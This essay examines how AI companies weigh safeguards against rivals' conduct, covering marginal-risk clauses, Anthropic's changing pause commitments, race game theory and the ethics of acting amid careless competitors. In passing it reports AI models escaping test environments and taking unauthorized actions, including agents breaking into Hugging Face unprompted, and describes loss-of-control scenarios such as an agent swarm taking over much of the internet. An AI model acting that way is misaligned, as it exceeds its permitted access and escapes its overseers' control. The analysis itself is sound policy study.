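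Some harms depend on how many people use a model. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, for example, mainly harms the people who ask it, so a large company that loosens its safety rules to match a small rival's can do far more damage than the rival did.

Suppose a rival has 10 million users and its model seriously harms 1 in 100,000 of them in a year. A more careful company has 100 million users, and its model seriously harms 1 in 1,000,000. Each model harms 100 people a year. If the more careful company lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, its total rises to 1,000.

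| | Harmed by the rival | Harmed by the company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company stays careful | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| The company matches its rival | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

The company could truthfully say it was no more careless than its competitor, even though five and a half times as many people were harmed as before.

Staying slightly more careful than the rival would not help much. If the company harmed 1 in 125,000 users, its rate of harm would still be 20% lower than its rival's, but it would harm 800 people, bringing the total to 900. Among OpenAI's conditions, only the ban on a meaningful rise in overall risk would rule this out. OpenAI's framework covers only severe, large-scale harms, so it wouldn't apply to ordinary bad medical advice, but the calculation is the same for any risk that grows with use.

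Strict safeguards can drive users to a less safe rival, as a company might object, and each user who leaves in this example faces ten times the risk. But on these figures, loosening never protects more people than staying strict, however many users leave. If 10 million left, the total would rise only to 290. If all 100 million left, it would be 1,100, the same as if the company matched its rival and kept them all.

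### How standards can erode

GovAI describes two ways in which comparisons with competitors could weaken safeguards across the industry. A single careless company could set off a sudden decline, or safeguards could erode gradually even if no company is careless.

#### Sudden erosion

If AI companies judge their safety rules against the least protected model available, one company that weakens its rules can quickly lower the standard for all of them. Suppose four companies have strong filters that stop their models from helping with biological weapons, and one removes its filters to win customers. The other three then have grounds to weaken theirs.

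OpenAI's conditions would slow this down but not rule it out. OpenAI would have to announce the change, which would give governments and the public a chance to object. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but if the rival's were very weak, OpenAI's could still be poor. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves. Two companies could each loosen their safeguards in response to a third and then find that the third had fixed its model.

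These clauses permit companies to loosen their safeguards but don't require it. A company might keep its filters to protect its reputation, because customers prefer them, or to limit its legal liability. Williams and colleagues point out that a company which adopts a safeguard and later weakens it would struggle to argue in court that it couldn't have foreseen the danger.

#### Gradual erosion

Risk can also rise through a series of small increases. Suppose each new model is 5% riskier than the models already available, and each company considers a 5% increase too small to matter. After 15 releases the risk has slightly more than doubled, and after 20 it is about 2.65 times its original level (1.05^20). Five companies would reach that level with four releases each, and each could correctly report that its latest model had added only 5%.

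The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, has warned that using marginal risk could lead to "risk creep" of this sort. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival might not prevent it, because more capable models could add risk while the safeguards stayed the same. The companies might also have nothing to announce, since none of them would have lowered a requirement.

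A fixed baseline would reveal the problem early. If every company had to keep the risk within 5% of its level in a particular year, the second release would already break the limit. Companies could still measure how much risk each model added beyond existing models, but they couldn't count the previous increase as part of the baseline.

A sudden loosening of safety rules is easier to notice and may provoke a public backlash, but it could cause harm before anyone reacts. Gradual loosening leaves more time to respond, but someone has to track the combined loosening across companies. A regulator could do that, whereas a single company sees mainly its own contribution.

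### When a safeguard really is wasted

The defence of these clauses is reasonable in principle. Safeguards take time and money, and filters can block legitimate researchers along with attackers. If a safeguard no longer prevents any harm, requiring a company to keep it because of an earlier promise makes nobody safer, and the company could spend the same effort on a safeguard that does prevent harm.

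This defence is strongest for misuse when an equally capable open-weight model is already widely available. The developer of that model can't take back downloaded copies, and users can remove its safeguards. An attacker who has a copy gains little from a second model that gives the same help. Similarly, expensive protection for a model's weights does little to prevent misuse if a thief could legally download an equally useful model.

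The case for loosening safeguards is weaker when the rival's model is available only through the rival's own service. The rival can later add filters or ban an attacker's account, and a company that has loosened its safeguards may then become the easiest place to get help. The company should also check whether its own model is better known or easier to use than the rival's, because attackers who would never have found the rival's model may use the company's.

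A competitor's weaker safeguards mostly don't justify a company loosening its own safeguards against accidents, because these protect the company's users whatever happens to the competitor's. The same reasoning applies to some broader social harms, such as people coming to rely on bad advice. These harms also tend to grow as more people use risky models.

The case for loosening safety rules when a competitor does less is weakest for loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes and people can't stop it. A rival's failure to control its model doesn't make another company's safeguards redundant. If two independent models each have a 1% chance of causing such an event, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, almost double the chance from one model. The danger could be higher still, because escaped models might exchange code or reinforce each other's harmful behaviour.

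OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is consistent with this. It had to deal with both its early test results for Astra and a break-in by another of its models at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It estimated that its extended monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI didn't make any of these measures conditional on its competitors doing the same, but it had just had a serious incident and was under pressure to respond.

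## The argument that a careful company must not fall behind

A company could keep every safeguard it has, whatever its rivals do, and still have to decide whether to go on building more capable models. Critics think a careful company should stop when it can't show that its next model will be safe. Anthropic's leaders reply that stopping alone could leave everyone less safe, and in February 2026 the company used this argument to withdraw its promise to pause. In outline, the argument runs:

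1. The total risk from AI depends on what all developers do.
2. If one careful company stops, its rivals will carry on.
3. A company that falls behind loses influence and the means to do useful safety research.
4. That influence and research lower the total risk by more than the company's own models raise it.
5. So a careful company that stops alone makes the world less safe.

The conclusion follows if the four claims before it are true, at least for a stop long enough that the company would lose its place near the front. None of the four claims is easy to check.

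### Testing the argument

#### Total risk depends on everyone

Anthropic writes in its current policy that what matters to society is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Hardly anyone disputes this, but the ecosystem includes Anthropic, which, as one of the two or three leading developers, probably contributes a large share of the risk. Each company also adds to the total chance that someone loses control of a model, so a rival's danger doesn't cancel out Anthropic's.

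Anthropic accepts some of this. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. The claim is sound, but it supports continuing over stopping only when combined with the other claims.

#### Rivals will carry on

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore withdrew its promise because of a forecast, though it said the situation looked likely enough to prepare for.

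The forecast may be too gloomy, because companies race partly to keep up with whoever is ahead. Amodei admits that being the leading company "also accelerates the field". If so, a leader that slowed down should reduce the pressure on the others. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some of their work in late summer 2026, within weeks of each other and before any formal agreement. But each had just discovered its own models breaking into real systems, so it is hard to say whether either company's restraint encouraged the other's. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping.

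Anthropic also has more than one rival. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. So at least one competitor would very likely pass Anthropic if it stopped for a year, though perhaps none would if it stopped for a month.

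#### Falling behind costs research and influence

Safety researchers need models to study, and if a company stopped building them today, its models might be too limited in a few years to help researchers understand newer ones. Amodei compares working on the alignment of early chatbots to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Those chatbots couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about models that can.

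However, a company that paused would have plenty to do until then. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which makes the bacteria comparison, also describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. That is a good reason to slow the whole industry, but it also means one company could pause for some time without running out of useful research.

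A company that falls behind may also lose less influence than the argument requires. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which the company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff, customers and good publicity leads others to copy them. He thinks this works best for the leader, but adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to push for first place.

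A company in tenth place would have less influence than one in second, though. Few recruits would turn down OpenAI for a company whose models were two years old, and such a company would have less revenue to spend on research. Anthropic would lose much of its influence if it stopped for a long time, but might lose little if it only slowed down. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei defended the company's record in October partly by saying that it had held back its Mythos model for four months. Anthropic was still among the leaders afterwards, although it had only delayed a release and had not stopped development.

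#### Influence outweighs the harm of taking part

This is the most disputed claim, and Anthropic's own evidence for it is mixed. When Anthropic replaced its policy in February, it reviewed what the earlier versions had achieved. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and some companies had added filters to block help with biological weapons. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had begun to require such frameworks. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and the White House accord that followed recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

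Anthropic also listed what had failed. It had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it could show other companies and governments the danger and persuade them to act, but its tests could rarely settle whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and economic growth. By Anthropic's account, then, it influenced other companies' documents more than it influenced governments' view of the danger.

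Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to adopt its safety practices, but its success also encourages them to build faster, and he considers even the best current practices "woefully inadequate". The evidence from recruiting may also be weaker than it looks, because someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its responsible practices. Mowshowitz worries that this could give the companies they turn down a false impression of how much those practices matter to recruits.

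A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used rough numbers to defend staying in the race. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when you build it and a 60% chance when anyone else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. Suppose Anthropic is one of three evenly matched companies, and the outcome depends on which of them first builds AI far more capable than people. The chance of a good outcome is about 67% if Anthropic stays and 60% if it leaves, assuming its presence doesn't affect the other two. If its presence makes them hurry and their chance of success falls to 50%, the advantage of staying disappears. If its example makes them more careful and their chance rises to 65%, the overall chance with Anthropic in the race is 70%.

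Nobody knows these figures, but the calculation shows that the answer can depend on Anthropic's effect on its rivals, even if Anthropic is much more careful than they are.

#### What follows for a lone pause

If all four claims are true, a careful company shouldn't stop for so long that it loses its place. It doesn't follow that the company should be first, that it must avoid even a short delay, or that it may release a model before the safeguards are ready. Amodei rejects the most aggressive reading, in which Anthropic would hurry to finish a safe AI before a rival finished an unsafe one. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

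Companies that are less careful than they think can also make this argument. Each can believe that its rivals are worse and that its own presence helps. At most a few can be right, and a company is badly placed to judge whether it is one of them.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the main test of the argument, because the company made a promise that conflicted with the argument and then withdrew it.

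| Version | If safeguards weren't ready | When competitors could change the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic would pause | Only in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic would not train or release the model | When another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general duty to pause | Duties to delay apply only in certain competitive situations |
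| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, but Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases | As in 3.0 |

The first version of Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model that reached a level needed that level's safeguards. Anthropic defined the second and third levels in detail and left the later ones largely blank, hoping to fill them in as it learned more. When it announced the policy, it said the system implicitly required a temporary pause in training if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe.

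Even under that version, Anthropic could imagine loosening the restrictions if, for example, a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's AI could help to prevent it. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with governments.

In October 2024 Anthropic made the clause much wider. It could now lower its required safeguards if any other frontier developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. The exception, which had covered something like a wartime emergency, now covered a careless competitor. The promise not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards remained,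 so a reader who knew only that promise would have thought the policy stricter than it was.

Anthropic made several smaller changes in the same period. Version 2.0 lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced staff to spend time running tests that they could have spent improving them. Version 2.1 dropped a commitment to work out the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its third-level safeguards, version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the company's security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model made little difference to the risk at that level. Each change has a plausible reason, but most made the policy easier to comply with.

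#### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Version 3.0 split the policy in two. One part lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and the other lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the second part unilaterally.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it plans to do itself is widest for models that could automate AI research. It recommends that every developer of such a model have a strong argument that even groups backed by the most powerful states couldn't steal and misuse it. That probably means security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep and analyse records of all its critical AI development, and publish its findings. A company could do all of this and still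 be unable to prevent a determined state from stealing its model.

Anthropic said it made the change because its tests were too ambiguous to support a public case for action, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible without help from others. RAND describes its fifth security level, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the point of the policy. The company deserves credit for changing the promise openly instead of weakening the definitions.

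Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that February that he didn't think it would help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, or that unilateral commitments made sense while competitors were racing ahead.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic gave another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He sees company policies partly as a way to try out practices that regulators can later require. If many developers have adopted a safeguard or agreed that it matters, a law requiring it becomes easier to write and pass. Companies' practices could then serve as a minimum for regulation if governments became serious about AI risk. A widely used safeguard can affect policy even if companies are able to break their promises.

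Karnofsky's reason is a good defence of publishing and testing safeguards, but a weaker defence of the promise to pause. That promise mattered only if Anthropic would keep it under pressure, which was never tested because the company never had to stop.

#### How critics received it

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, conceded that Anthropic had technically reserved the right to change its policy, but called the decision to do so a "gut punch". He read Anthropic's account of its own history as evidence that the old commitments had worked. Anthropic says the policy led it to treat safeguards as requirements for launching models, and that this led it to develop its filters. If staff work harder on a safeguard when a launch depends on it, dropping that requirement reduces the pressure on them.

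Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons, publishing regular risk reports, and protecting employees who report breaches. Mowshowitz therefore went a little too far when he concluded that there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent". But the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which partly replaced the old requirements, is a list of public safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on and can change. The company says it will try not to make a goal easier simply because it can't meet it.

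Other critics complained that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding. The written policy was not strictly binding, since from 2024 it contained an exception for competitors and Anthropic could always revise it. But that does not help anyone who joined the company, or defended it in public, because an employee had told them it would stop if it had to. Few people read the footnotes to a company's promise, and most rely on how the company explains it.

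Williams and Freund, who analysed version 3.0 for GovAI, judged that the new policy gives outsiders more to read and is franker about what one company can't do alone. But they also thought there were now fewer situations in which outsiders could say Anthropic had to stop.

### What the current policy requires

#### Three situations involving competitors

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic makes commitments that depend on its rivals. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

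| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall safety, and delay until it does |
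| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

Anthropic commits to delay in two situations. If it is far ahead, it can wait without falling behind, and if all its rivals are careful, it won't undercut them. Neither commitment applies in the harder case, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the duty to delay until its safeguards match those of the careful companies, though it would still have to try to adopt any better safeguard that was feasible.

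A delay by the leader is also limited, because Anthropic must wait only while it believes it has a significant lead, and waiting uses up the lead. If it were four months ahead, this commitment could hardly delay it much longer than that, even if making the model safe took longer.

The definition of "highly capable" also matters, and Anthropic has narrowed it. A model counts if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the earlier pace of AI progress. If the normal rate were a ninefold gain a year in effective computing power (more hardware combined with better algorithms), a year's gain would have to be roughly 81-fold to count. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold isn't met when AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace of progress stays the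 same. It reasoned that such a trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of a runaway acceleration. The change makes sense for that purpose, but it also postpones the duties attached to the threshold.

#### When rivals' risk decides the case

Anthropic can also justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger other companies' models pose anyway. If it judges that the industry's total risk is high and relies partly on this argument, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

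If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. This check is useful because the argument is highly self-serving, and the board and the trust have less day-to-day responsibility for competing with rivals. OpenAI's clause on rivals' safeguards requires public disclosure but no such approval.

A weakness of the check is that it applies only if someone at Anthropic first decides that the argument played a major role. Executives who think the risk from their own models is low have no need to mention competitors, even if competition influenced how they read the evidence.

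### A game between two companies

Game theorists study this kind of problem with payoff tables. Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to race or hold back. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by holding back together. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the argument against pausing alone is that a company that does so gets 1 because it holds back while the other races.

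In a prisoner's dilemma that the companies play only once, better information doesn't give them a reason to hold back. If inspectors proved to A that B was holding back, A would still gain by racing. A promise helps only if a company would lose more by breaking it than it would gain by racing. Racing is worth exactly one point more than holding back in both columns, so the loss in staff, customers or reputation would have to be worth more than one point. A company that can revise its promise with notice and an explanation loses less than one that breaks it, which is one reason outsiders give less weight to promises that the company can rewrite.

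Now suppose the payoff from racing alone is 2.5 instead of 4. It might be lower because customers distrust a reckless company, courts make it pay for accidents, or its own leaders fear what they would be building.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A races | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by holding back if B does too, but should still race if B races. The companies can end up both holding back or both racing, depending on what each expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

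A's best choice depends on the probability *p* that B holds back. Holding back gives A an average of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Racing gives 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above two thirds. If A thinks the chance is 50%, it should race, for an average of 2.25 rather than 2. If inspections raise its confidence to 80%, it should hold back, for an average of 2.6 rather than 2.4.

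Verification can change what a company does in the stag hunt, and a promise that depends on what competitors do suits that game well. A company risks little by promising "we will if you will" when both sides want to hold back and can check on each other. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors has this form. In the one-off prisoner's dilemma, the same promise would achieve nothing, because each side would prefer to race even after the other had kept its word.

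Trust is harder when there are more companies. Suppose A has four rivals, is 90% sure that each will hold back, and thinks the arrangement would fail if even one raced. If the rivals choose independently, the chance that all four hold back is 0.9^4, or about 66%. That is just short of the two thirds A needs to hold back itself, so A would race even though it trusts each rival individually.

A law could change the game more thoroughly. If the state took 1.5 points from any company that raced, whatever its rivals did, a company in the prisoner's dilemma would get 2.5 points for racing alone and 0.5 for racing alongside its rival. Holding back would then be better in both columns, and neither company would have to trust the other as long as it believed the state would catch it if it raced.

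Companies also have more reason to hold back when they face the same choice repeatedly. A company that cheats in the prisoner's dilemma gains one point now, but if its rival races from then on, it loses one point in every later round. Holding back is the better choice if the chance of each further round is above one half and rivals detect cheating quickly. The danger in AI is that a company may think one big lead would end the contest, leaving no later rounds in which its rival could punish it.

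The payoffs are the companies' own. They leave out everyone else, who might lose far more from a race than either company does.

### The argument in late 2026

#### From one company's pause to a common pace

By 1 September Anthropic had paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions. According to Axios, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. Some of its leaders and many of its staff signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the slowdown was a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and companies' separate decisions to slow down when they saw fit were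 neither predictable nor verifiable.

Later that month Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

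His plan had three steps. First, each company would give embedded evaluators employee-like access. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step and left the others to coordination, some of which he said was legally difficult without government support. In the game, embedded evaluators make each company more confident that its rivals are holding back. They are the easiest step for one company to take, and the later steps are hard to trust without evaluators in place.

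Observers in China are wary of the proposal. An analysis from Fudan University describes Anthropic's pause as conditional on laboratories in several countries suspending work together and proving it, and infers that both the United States and China would have to take part. It also presents the proposal as part of a longer effort by Anthropic to build a reputation for safety while working on defence and cybersecurity. A Chinese company that holds this view may suspect that the offer is a way to preserve Anthropic's lead, and in a stag hunt that kind of suspicion keeps both sides racing.

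#### The research threshold

Anthropic's own commitments to delay came close to having a practical effect that autumn. The company had told prospective investors that it might soon meet its threshold for automated AI research, and METR thought it plausible that Anthropic already had.

Crossing the threshold probably wouldn't have forced a delay, however, because the commitments to delay don't cover the situation the industry was in. American companies were only a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that nobody else would soon have such a model. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that models from several companies had escaped their test environments that summer, so Anthropic could not easily have claimed that all its competitors had contained catastrophic risk.

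#### An open letter and a call to leave

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic went public, critics published an open letter called the MisAnthropic Statement. They wrote that Anthropic warns of AI that could improve itself and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, count more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that led the effort, accused the company of recklessness in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

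The charge of inconsistency is weaker than it sounds. Someone can consistently fear a technology and think it safer in their own hands, for the reasons given in the argument against pausing alone. But the share sale makes it harder to trust the company when it gives those reasons, because Anthropic now has many more owners who benefit if it concludes that it must keep up.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had gone further in October with a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The argument for staying resembles the companies' own, since a safety researcher who resigns gives up influence and may be replaced by somebody less careful. But Amodei's account of recruiting partly supports Bengio. If companies change their practices because a few candidates choose a rival, they might also change them because experienced staff leave and say why. One quiet resignation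 probably achieves little. It might achieve a lot if most of a company's safety team left, but the people who remained would then control that company's models.

#### What Anthropic paused on 30 November

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November covered several separate measures, including a six-week pause in training. Some headlines described it as a six-week pause in releasing the company's next model.

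| What Anthropic held back | Until when |
|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Its filters against misuse improve; no date given |
| Full use of one frontier model inside the company | Not specified; it limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring |
| Pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training | January at the earliest, at least six weeks late |
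| Use of new frontier models to help train later ones | Two weeks after each is ready, as an experiment |

Anthropic kept its existing models available, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, and more than 100 technical staff moved from building more capable models to projects such as alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the training delay. He wrote that it could last longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, but still called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

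Anthropic didn't make any of this conditional on competitors doing the same, so for a short time it did alone what it had said in February it couldn't promise to do. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. Six weeks is roughly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12% to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese models. The company's shares at first jumped on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have liked the caution or thought six weeks would make no difference.

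Outsiders couldn't easily tell how much Anthropic had given up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if such a public claim were false, someone would probably blow the whistle. Embedded evaluators could find out by checking what Anthropic had planned before the announcement and how it used its computers afterwards. Anthropic has begun working with three such groups, METR, SecureBio and Accenture.

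Some critics think the whole approach is too slow. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. That is far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the offer of an agreement was serious, then try hard to negotiate. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This plan accepts that one side can't stop for ever, but treats a pause as a first step that might change what rivals do, whereas the argument against a lone pause takes their behaviour as given.

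Amodei's preferred answer is a law that would block any company from training or releasing models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to limiting the computing power used for AI research because it rewards companies that make their models safer sooner.

#### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, with the limits rising over time. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

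So two leading rivals had asked for collective restraint within hours of each other. If both meant it, the industry looks more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, and the claim that rivals would keep racing regardless is weaker than it was in February. But a company that wanted to race could have said the same things, which is why the method of checking matters so much.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Companies already calculate it, and a single number would make a limit easy to state. On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected to the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. It would also push them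 towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks and can become much more capable without predicting text any better.

Kaplan's objection is a serious one for any agreement of this kind. If a company can stay nominally under the limit while its models keep improving, its rivals learn little from the figure it reports and have no more reason than before to hold back.

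## What a company owes morally when its rivals do less

Until companies agree on limits and can check that everyone keeps them, a careful company has to decide how to behave alongside careless ones. The argument against one company pausing alone is about strategy, or which course leads to the least danger, but the decision is also a matter of duty. When some companies fail to protect the public, the duty of the others might shrink, grow or stay the same. Philosophers have worked on this question for decades, mostly using examples about charity, weapons and bribery.

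### Fair shares and slack

The philosopher Liam Murphy thinks that beneficence, the duty to help people in need, doesn't require more of us when others fail to do their part. Under a simple utilitarian principle, people must keep giving until another gift would hurt them as much as it helped someone else, so each giver owes more when others give less. According to a review of Murphy's book *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Murphy adds a "compliance condition", under which people who do their part never owe more than they would if everyone did. Suppose ten people could end a food shortage by giving £100 each, and five give nothing. On Murphy's view the other five still owe £100 each, although the relief fund is £500 short.

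In *Taking up the slack?* (2013), David Miller considers cases where many agents could avert a harm by acting together and could divide the work fairly. He argues that if some of them don't do their share, that responsibility stays with them and doesn't pass to the people who have already done theirs.

Critics find the fair-share view hard to accept in an emergency. Suppose two children are drowning, two adults are nearby, and one adult walks away. On the fair-share view, the other adult may save one child and go home. Having to save the second child would be unfair to the rescuer, but being left to drown would be far worse for the child, who did nothing to cause the unfairness. The rescuer does have a complaint against the adult who left. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* argues that people who fail to contribute treat the others unfairly if they are to blame for ignoring good reasons to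 act and if somebody else has to take up the burden.

The dispute is over whether one's duty rises or stays the same when others do less. Neither Murphy nor Miller argues that the five remaining donors may give only £50 because the others gave nothing.

### From helping people to endangering them

These views concern help, which people can divide into shares, but the duty not to endanger others usually can't be divided. Each driver on a road must drive carefully, even if all the others speed. If Murphy's condition applies here at all, a careful AI company still owes what it would owe if every company were careful, which includes adequate safeguards on its own models.

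A filter might cost a company 2% of its revenue if all its competitors had one too, but 10% if they didn't, because some customers would leave. Murphy's condition could be read as a limit on sacrifice, so that the company never has to give up more than 2%. Such a limit is plausible for gifts to charity, but if it applied to danger, it would allow a taxi driver to speed because faster competitors were taking all the passengers. The driver would lose income by driving safely, but pedestrians never agreed to take on more risk to prevent that loss.

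Some dangers depend on the total that everyone contributes, so a safe limit can be divided into shares. Suppose a river can safely absorb 100 tonnes of waste a year, and ten factories may each release 10 tonnes. If nine of them release 11 tonnes each, the tenth can safely release only 1 tonne, and it arguably has a duty to cut back to that. If the nine release 50 tonnes each and everything in the river is already dead, the tenth factory's waste may do no further harm, and it has less reason to hold back. So other people's failures can raise or lower a duty, depending on whether one's own restraint still protects anybody.

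Once an equally capable open-weight model is widely available, one company's safeguards against misuse may prevent little harm. With loss of control, a careless company is more likely to add to the risk even if its rivals are careless too.

AI companies can also take up slack in Murphy's and Miller's sense. A careful company could give away its filters, or help governments trace attacks that criminals carried out with a competitor's model. It can fairly object to having to make up for its rivals' negligence in these ways, but that objection doesn't apply to securing its own model.

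### "If I don't, someone worse will"

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with poor health and a young family. An older colleague offers to find him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such research. The colleague replies that the work will go ahead anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a chemist with no scruples, who would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

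If only the results count, George should apparently take the job and work slowly. Williams thought George would be right to refuse. On his view, people are especially responsible for what they themselves do, and a morality that requires George to abandon his deepest convictions whenever someone else's plans make that useful destroys his integrity.

George's colleague assumes that somebody else will do the work, that the replacement will do at least as much harm, that refusing will have no other good effects, and that only the difference George makes to the outcome matters. Williams attacked the last assumption. Jonathan Glover largely accepted it and examined the others in a 1975 paper, later translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), roughly "It makes no difference whether or not I do it".

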